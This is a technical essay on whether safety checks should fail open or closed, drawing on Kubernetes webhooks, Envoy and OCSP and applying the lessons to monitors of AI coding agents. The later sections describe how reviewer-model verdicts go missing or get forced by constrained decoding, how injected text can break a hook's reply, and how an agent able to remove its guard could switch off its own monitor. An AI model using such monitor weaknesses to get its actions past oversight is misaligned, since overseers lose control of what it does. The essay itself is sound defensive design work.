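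Certificate authorities are phasing out the live check, OCSP. zhullyb (2025) dates the turning point to August 2023, when the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to stop requiring it. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, so the shutdown isn't strong evidence about soft-fail. Some software still depended on OCSP, and Google Trust Services postponed removing its own support until May 2026 because customers had asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

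### Admission webhooks in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that Kubernetes manages. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to its API server, for example to start a pod, the smallest unit of software that Kubernetes runs. An admission webhook is a separate program that the API server calls before accepting a change. It does much the same job as a coding agent's hook.

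Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* specifies the reply. Without its outer wrapper, a refusal looks like this:

```json
{ "uid": "705ab4f5-6393-11e8-b7cc-42010a800002", "allowed": false }
```

The first field repeats the request's identifier, which ties the decision to that request. The second field gives the decision and must be true or false. A working webhook therefore always sends a decision, so the API server can treat a missing decision as a fault. Claude Code can't do this with its hooks.

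If a call to an admission webhook fails, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the request continues as if the webhook had allowed it (`Ignore`) or the API server rejects it (`Fail`). The server counts rejections caused by failed calls separately from those in which a webhook returned "false", so an administrator can tell whether a webhook is denying requests or calls to it are failing. The documentation's sample data counts both invalid replies and timeouts as failed calls.

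In the beta version of this interface, `failurePolicy` defaulted to `Ignore`. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the stable version changed the default to `Fail` and cut the default time limit from 30 seconds to 10. The guide doesn't explain the change. Both versions were available from Kubernetes 1.16 until 1.22, which removed the beta, so administrators had several releases to adapt. But administrators who updated only the version number in a file that didn't set `failurePolicy` also changed the check from fail-open to fail-closed.

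Kubernetes' choice of `Fail` as the default for admission webhooks is probably the closest precedent for changing the default in coding agents. Its developers chose `Fail` even though they couldn't know whether a given webhook enforced a security rule or just filled in a missing label.

### Outages that blocked their own repair

The new default can block valid changes when a webhook fails, as happened in an incident reported by the UK's Ministry of Justice (2020). Its platform team had installed a component with a webhook that validated ingress rules, which route outside traffic to a service. A new copy of the component couldn't start because of a resource limit at Amazon's cloud service. Calls to the webhook then failed, and the cluster refused every new ingress rule. The team took 3 hours and 17 minutes to resolve the problem.

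Failures are harder to repair when the webhook runs in the cluster it guards. Opletal's *Dealing with a Google Kubernetes Engine Cluster Outage* describes a test cluster at the company Heureka that used Gatekeeper, a program that checks changes against a set of policies. The cluster ran on cheap machines that Google replaced every 24 hours, and one round of replacements left no Gatekeeper pod running. New Gatekeeper pods couldn't start because a running Gatekeeper pod had to approve them first.

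Heureka's engineers had partly anticipated this. They had switched off the strict rules for Gatekeeper's own pods and for the cluster's system components, but the API server still called the webhook about them. With no pod available to answer, requests that the webhook would have approved failed. Google's support staff needed more than two weeks to find the cause.

Zwindler (2026), in *Kyverno killed my API Server. Again*, reports a tighter circular dependency. After an upgrade, the API server of a staging cluster had to create an object describing the cluster's network addresses, but a fail-closed webhook belonging to Kyverno, another policy checker, had to approve it first. According to Zwindler, the server couldn't reach Kyverno until the network worked, and the network couldn't start until the object existed.

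Kubernetes never runs webhooks on changes to webhook configurations, so an administrator can recover by deleting a broken one. Zwindler's team normally did this, but it requires a working API server, and theirs wouldn't start. They had to change its startup settings to turn off all validating webhooks, let the network come up, and then turn the webhooks back on.

`Ignore` might not have prevented this outage, because the failure policy doesn't apply when a webhook refuses a request. The log in Zwindler's post shows that the webhook "denied the request" because of a network error, whereas the Ministry of Justice's log shows a failure to call the webhook. Kyverno may have been running, failed to reach the API server, and returned that error as a refusal.

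A fail-open check can also block requests if its time limit is too long. Egan, in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, describes an upgrade at a client of the consultancy Jetstack. The API server tried to update a configuration object, timed out waiting for an unresponsive webhook, and never became healthy. Google's automatic repair then kept destroying and recreating the cluster's nodes. Egan doesn't give the webhook's failure policy, but the fail-open setting, `Ignore`, might not have helped. If a webhook's time limit is longer than the limit on the whole request, the request fails before the policy takes effect.

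The webhook in that case had policies only for ingress rules and services, but the API server called it for every type of object, including configuration objects. The team deleted the webhook's configuration to restore the cluster and later limited the webhook to ingress rules and services.

Three of these four outages hit development or staging clusters, where engineers expect some breakage. Like the bug reports about hooks, these accounts can't show whether lockouts are more common than missed refusals.

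### Time limits, narrow scope and exemptions

Most of the official advice aims to make fail-closed checks less disruptive. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends running several copies of a webhook and giving each a short time limit, since a good webhook typically answers in milliseconds. A short limit turns slow answers into refusals, so it works only if the webhook is fast. A long limit can let a failing webhook disrupt other requests. The hosting company SysEleven has seen failing webhook calls clog the API server until unrelated requests timed out, including the attempt to fix the webhook.

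The guide also tells administrators to exclude the cluster's system components and the webhook's own pods from the webhook's checks. This exclusion would have prevented Heureka's outage. Google Cloud checks its customers' clusters for webhooks that intercept system components or have no running pod to serve them, and recommends repairs. From version 1.37, Kubernetes by default no longer calls webhooks for certain read-only requests about identity and permissions.

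Knowing which objects to exempt is difficult. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* points out that an ordinary-looking configuration object may be the lock that keeps two copies of a system component from acting at the same time. Zwindler's team already filtered its webhook's traffic but didn't know about an object type that Kubernetes had recently added.

Exemptions also create gaps. If a webhook skips objects with a certain label, anyone who can add that label can avoid the check. An exemption based on who makes the request is safer. In an example called "breakglass", Kubernetes' documentation shows a fail-closed webhook that skips requests from users with a special permission.

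For webhooks that modify requests, the guide recommends `Ignore`, followed by a separate check of the final result. If the webhook is down, requests that already comply can still go through, and enforcement depends only on the later check, which catches requests that needed a change.

For simple rules, Kubernetes' developers recommend avoiding the call by using policies that the API server evaluates itself. These policies don't depend on a network connection, but they can still contain errors, so each has a failure setting as well. The reference for Kubernetes 1.36 gives `Fail` as the default for this setting too.

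### Why Gatekeeper and Envoy differ

Gatekeeper overrides Kubernetes' default and sets its main webhook to `Ignore`, so it fails open. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that its developers can't know how reliable a given cluster is. They rely on a regular audit to find any bad objects that got through while the webhook was down. According to an early README, Gatekeeper failed open because the webhook ran as a single copy, and it would probably switch to failing closed once several copies worked. Gatekeeper now runs several, but version 3.17 still failed open.

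A second Gatekeeper webhook fails closed. It checks changes to namespaces, the sections into which administrators divide a cluster, because a label on a namespace can exempt everything in it from Gatekeeper's policies. Few requests change namespaces, so an outage of this webhook blocks little work, whereas a missed check could leave a whole namespace exempt.

Envoy is a proxy that passes requests between services. Its external authorization filter sends each incoming request to a checking service and, as Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)* specifies, lets it through only if the status is `OK`. If the call itself fails, the filter refuses the request unless the administrator has turned on `failure_mode_allow`. Envoy's filter for limiting how many requests a client may send lets traffic through on failure unless the administrator has turned on `failure_mode_deny`.

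| Check | Default when the call fails | Time limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Kubernetes webhook, beta interface | Continues | 30 seconds |
| Kubernetes webhook, stable interface | Blocks | 10 seconds |
| Gatekeeper, policies | Continues | 3 seconds in its sample configuration |
| Gatekeeper, namespace labels | Blocks | 3 seconds in its sample configuration |
| Envoy, authorization | Blocks | 0.2 seconds |
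| Envoy, request limits | Continues | 0.02 seconds |

Envoy's two defaults make sense because missing a few counts in a request limiter rarely matters, while a missed authorization check can expose someone's data. Kubernetes (2022) suggests the same division for webhooks, with critical controls failing closed and less critical ones failing open.

In the forum thread *RBAC Fails closed if service related to envoyExtAuthHttp is deleted*, a user of Istio, which builds on Envoy, complained that deleting one service or mistyping one name blocked all traffic, and wanted configuration mistakes to fail open. Someone replied that access control always fails closed, but that the user could limit which requests need the check. Making an exception for configuration mistakes would be unwise, since a mistyped name would then silently remove the protection.

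A security advisory on GitHub shows the risk of Envoy's other setting, `failure_mode_allow`. Clients could cause the proxy to send the checking service an invalid request, and if an administrator had turned the setting on, the failed check let them through without authorization. Unlike Langley's attackers, these clients didn't need to control the network, because they could influence the contents of the check.

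### What carries over to agents

The Envoy flaw is a better model than the fake Wi-Fi hotspot for how a coding agent's hook can fail. An attacker can plant text in the request that breaks the hook's reply, much as quotation marks broke the reply of the `git push` hook. The hotspot attack doesn't carry over, because a script on the user's own computer has no network connection to cut. Langley's objection to soft-fail applies wherever the party being checked can make the check fail. It is much weaker for faults unrelated to the request, such as a missing helper program.

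The usual reasons for failing open are also weaker for a local script, which doesn't depend on hotel Wi-Fi or on a distant server that could be overloaded. Envoy's sample configurations likewise put the checking service on the same machine as the proxy. An agent's closest equivalent to Chrome's pushed list is a set of permission rules that the runtime already holds. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, still apply when a hook is down.

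Reviewer models are more like OCSP servers, because many users depend on one company's service. Failing closed is still easier to justify for them than it was for browsers, because an agent can wait a few seconds and try again, while a person looking at an error page may switch browsers. The same company also often runs the agent's own model, so an outage that affects both would have stopped the work anyway.

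In Kubernetes, admission webhooks can't block an administrator from removing a broken webhook. A similar rule would help users whose agent is locked by a broken guard, but the agent shouldn't be able to use it, because it could then switch off its own monitor. Clusters handle this by giving administrators and programs separate permissions. A coding agent often runs with its user's permissions, which makes it harder to let only the user remove the guard. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to remove it.

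Gatekeeper's reliance on audits suits AI agents only when someone can reverse their actions. Its developers warn that an audit can't find a forbidden deletion, because the deleted object is no longer there to inspect, and they suggest failing closed for more reliable enforcement. A reviewer can later find and undo an agent's edit to a file under version control, as they could a bad object in a cluster, but if the agent has emptied a database or sent a payment, the review comes too late.

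## How often verdicts are unusable, and what refusing them costs

Researchers who use language models as judges count unreadable answers because each one is a missing data point. Their studies therefore report failure rates, which bug reports can't provide. Few of these judges approve tool calls, but like a reviewer model, they read a text, apply a policy and return one of a few permitted answers.

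### Rates from zero to a quarter

The closest match to a coding agent's monitor is the filter in *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026), which checks a developer's prompt for passwords and confidential data before the agent's model sees it. The paper tested four models in this role. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), models read records of agents' actions and called each one safe or unsafe. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the judges mostly chose the better of two answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) covers judges that give scores from 1 to 10, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) covers a judge that labels responses from repeated safety tests.

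| Study | Judge | What counted as unusable | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Ministral 8B | Reply isn't valid JSON (927 prompts each) | 0% |
| Park and colleagues | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Same | 10.1% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 15.5% |
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No verdict after tolerant parsing and up to two retries | 0% |
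| Weng and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Same (735 verdicts) | 20.8% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro, free text | No verdict found (about 1,600 replies) | About 24% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5, free text | Same | About 0% |
| Ayyagari | Four judges, schema enforced | No valid verdict | At most 0.2% |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | Seven judges | No valid score found | Under 3% each |
| *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* | One judge | No label found by tolerant parsing (72,620 replies) | 0% |

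The highest rates need some explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. Ayyagari had given it the smallest reasoning allowance it accepts, so its 24% rate doesn't reflect ordinary use. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash is too low because it leaves out 55 of 300 records on which the model had already returned malformed JSON.

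The rates also depend on the parser. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that most models above 1.5 billion parameters put the requested JSON somewhere in their reply, but only a few consistently returned only the JSON. A parser that requires pure JSON would therefore reject many answers that a parser that searches the reply for JSON would accept.

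Park and colleagues designed their filter to block a prompt whenever the model's reply isn't valid JSON, but in their evaluation they used a fallback parser to recover such replies. With the fallback parser, their main model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts. If its invalid replies were spread evenly across harmless and sensitive prompts, the filter as designed would have blocked about 13% of the harmless ones.

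A tolerant parser can also have a zero failure rate and still return wrong verdicts. The parser in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched each reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the parser recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed only because the totals contradicted transcripts they had read. A parser that searched for "allow" before "disallow" would make the same error.

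A model's rate of unusable verdicts in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one large Qwen3 model almost always returned usable verdicts in most settings, but often failed to in Greek when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Some judges there also returned valid but empty JSON. Training for the format helps, but not always. Most of the code-checking models in *Aletheia* (2026) had learned it almost perfectly, but one with 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time because it often kept writing without stopping.

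Good formatting also doesn't indicate good judgment. In the prompt-filter test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b stopped 96.5% of sensitive prompts despite its poorly formatted replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% with perfect JSON.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Constrained decoding removes, at each step, every token after which no valid reply would be possible. *ChopChop* (2025) defines the condition that the text must meet at every step:

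$$\text{completable}(\omega, \Phi) = \exists\, \omega' \in \Sigma^{*}.\ \Phi(\omega\omega')$$

Here $\omega$ is the text so far, $\omega'$ is some continuation, and $\Phi$ is the rule that the finished reply must satisfy. If the schema permits only the verdicts "allow" and "deny", and the model has written `{"decision": "`, the next token must begin one of those two words.

Constraining a model's output to a schema is very effective at preventing malformed output. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt. Each model produced schema-valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints, and on all 14 with them. In Ayyagari's experiments, enforcing a schema cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unusable output from about 24% to at most 0.2%.

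However, the constraint can't ensure that the verdict matches the model's judgment. Suppose a reviewer model is about to write "I would deny this". For the first word, it gives "I" a probability of 90%, "allow" 6% and "deny" 4%. The constraint rules out "I", so a decoder that picks the most likely remaining word writes "allow", and the runtime receives a valid approval. Without the constraint, a fail-closed runtime would have blocked the action because it couldn't parse the reply.

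*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema" and warns that a rigid schema can leave a small model no room to reason. Ayyagari's schema reduces that risk by putting a written explanation before the verdict.

A valid reply can also be incomplete. One of Chavan's tasks called for a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints, and this passed because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

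Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises tool parameters that are valid under the schema, but such a guarantee covers only replies that the model finishes and the runtime receives. A reply can still hit a length limit or arrive after the runtime has stopped waiting. A similarly named setting from another provider may also do less. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting for JSON output and silently returned ordinary prose. A runtime therefore still has to parse and check what it receives.

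Once a schema is enforced, verdicts that change between runs are a bigger problem than verdicts lost to parsing failures, and even a perfect parser can't catch them because each verdict is valid on its own. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical input, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable. Two runs disagreed on as few as 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and up to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

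### Malformed output that looked like a weak model

A high failure rate may reflect the software around a model. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) tested coding agents on Java projects and had a language model review each complete session and explain its score. Kimi K2.6 came last of 17 entries, scoring 28 out of 100, 17 points below the next-lowest entry.

The scores alone suggested a poor coding agent. But 20 of 21 written reviews of its tool use reported arguments that didn't parse, and 17 described the same mistake, an extra layer of braces. An invented example looks like this:

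```text
Expected:  { "path": "README.md" }
Received:  { "": { "path": "README.md" } }
```

Podivilov and colleagues traced the fault to a parser at OpenRouter, the service they used to access the model. In 20 of the 21 reviews, the agent used some tools successfully when the arguments arrived without the wrapper. A model that adds the wrapper only some of the time would produce the same pattern, so this evidence alone doesn't establish the cause. Running the same model through a second provider would distinguish between the two explanations.

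The program that runs the agent can also cause malformed output. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's malformed tool calls largely disappeared once the program showed the model which parameters each tool takes. These cases concern tool calls, but a reviewer model's verdict passes through the same kinds of software. A published failure rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, provider, prompt and parser, and an update to any of them can change it.

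### One lost verdict in a thousand

Even a low rate of unusable verdicts adds up over a long session. Suppose that 0.1% of verdicts are unusable, that failures are independent and that a session has 500 checked calls. A fail-closed runtime has a 39% chance ($1-0.999^{500}$) of blocking at least one call because it lacks a usable verdict. If it queries the monitor again after each failure, and the second attempt is independent of the first, both fail one time in a million. The chance of blocking at least one call in the session then falls to about 0.05%.

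The last column below assumes instead that half of all failures are certain to repeat.

| Unusable verdicts | No retry | One independent retry | One retry, half of failures repeat |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 63% | 0.2% | 39% |
| 3% | Almost 100% | 36% | Almost 100% |

The measurements suggest that failures repeat. In Ayyagari's free-text test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one comparison failed in all ten runs, while most had at least nine readable verdicts. If each run had failed independently 24% of the time, only about 27% of comparisons would have had that many. Weng and colleagues lost 20.8% of verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash even after allowing two retries. Many of those retries probably reproduced the fault, since three independent attempts would all fail that often only if each failed 59% of the time.

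A retry usually sends the same text to the same model, so a repeated failure isn't surprising. Kimi K2.6 did little better when it received error messages naming the missing fields. According to 15 of the 21 reviews, it sent back nearly identical arguments, sometimes with more nesting. Retries help most with temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, and least with a fault in the request itself or an outage that continues through the second attempt.

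### When asking again repeats the action

Querying a monitor twice is normally harmless because the action hasn't run yet. After the runtime sends the call to a tool, a missing or malformed reply is more serious because the tool may already have acted.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied this in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* by injecting faults into a controller that sits between an agent and the services that carry out its actions. They replaced the agent with scripted requests, so no language model took part. They ran 2,400 episodes, one for each combination of 12 situations, 50 input variants and four error-handling policies. A separate ledger recorded every action the services actually performed.

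There are three separate questions about an action: whether it was permitted, whether it took effect, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence of that. If the controller's permission check refuses an action, the action was not permitted and nothing ran. If a service reports definitely that it did nothing, the controller can safely try another service. It did so in all 50 such episodes and completed each action once. A policy that stopped after every error completed none of them.

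In 150 episodes, a service performed the action but its reply went missing, arrived malformed or lacked the required evidence. The policy that retried after every error performed the action twice in all 150. The controller instead recorded the outcome as unknown and tried no other service. In another 50 episodes, the service timed out before doing anything. A retry would have been safe, but the controller couldn't detect this and left the action undone.

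Strict parsing has different consequences before and after an action. A runtime that rejects a malformed safety verdict can still block the action. But when it rejects a malformed reply from a payment service, the payment may already have gone through, and an agent that mistakes the parsing error for a declined payment may pay again.

A more conventional combination of the same safeguards matched the controller on every fault, so the result is stronger evidence for the distinction than for the product. The faults were deliberate, so the counts don't measure how often replies go missing in practice.

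### When blocking is worth it

Suppose a verdict is still unusable after any retries. Let $q$ be the chance that it was a denial, $H$ the harm of running an action that the monitor would have denied, and $C$ the cost of blocking one that it would have approved. Running the action has an expected cost of $qH$, and blocking it costs $(1-q)C$. Blocking is better when

$$qH > (1-q)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{C}{H+C}$$

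If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.1%. If it is only 50 times as bad, as it might be for an edit that a developer can easily undo, $q$ has to exceed about 2%.

The rule doesn't depend on the overall failure rate, which determines only how often the runtime has to make this choice. $q$ depends on which verdicts get lost. If approvals and denials are equally likely to be lost, $q$ is the monitor's usual share of denials, which was about 1% in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot. That is ten times the threshold for the 1,000-to-1 case, so running the action would be the better choice only if denials were lost less than about a tenth as often as approvals. In the 50-to-1 case, 1% is below the threshold, so running the action is already the better choice.

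Failures needn't affect denials and approvals equally. If denials were ten times as likely as approvals to get lost, the same 1% share would give a $q$ of about 9%. For a hook like the one that pasted the refused command into its denial, $q$ was 1. Retries can also raise $q$, because they fix temporary faults but not those caused by the request itself.

Some developers let an action proceed when its safety check crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put small programs called gates in front of a simulated airline's booking tools. They let a call proceed if its gate crashed, to avoid new wrongful blocks. The gates rejected 132 calls in 250 conversations, which is 2.6% of checked calls even if each conversation contained 20, which seems a high estimate. At that rate, if crashes happened at random, blocking calls after a crash would be better whenever a forbidden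 booking change did more than about 37 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

The calculation treats every rejection as correct, although some were wrong. One gate was correct all 161 times it fired in an audit, but another was correct only 5% of the time. For an unreliable monitor, $q$ should be the chance that the lost verdict was a *correct* denial, which makes blocking harder to justify.

The same experiment gives some indication of $C$. When a gate rejected a call, it returned a reason, and the agent could try something else. The share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates in place, so the blocks did more good than harm overall. A block made because there is no usable verdict gives the agent less information, though, and $C$ is much higher if the block ends an unattended overnight run.

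None of these studies measures $q$ for a monitor of tool calls. They count unreadable replies without recording what the judge would have decided, and most of them cover research judges on fixed test sets. *Inside the Unfair Judge* found a similar mix of failure types on original and altered inputs, but that doesn't show whether approvals and denials fail equally often. For reviewer models, a vendor could estimate $q$ by rerunning the judge on requests whose verdicts were lost. Ayyagari's repeated runs would allow the same kind of estimate for answer comparisons. The vendor's estimate would miss requests that fail every time, and it would hold only for ordinary use. An attacker who can make a monitor fail has a reason to do so only when the monitor would have denied the request, which pushes $q$ towards 1.
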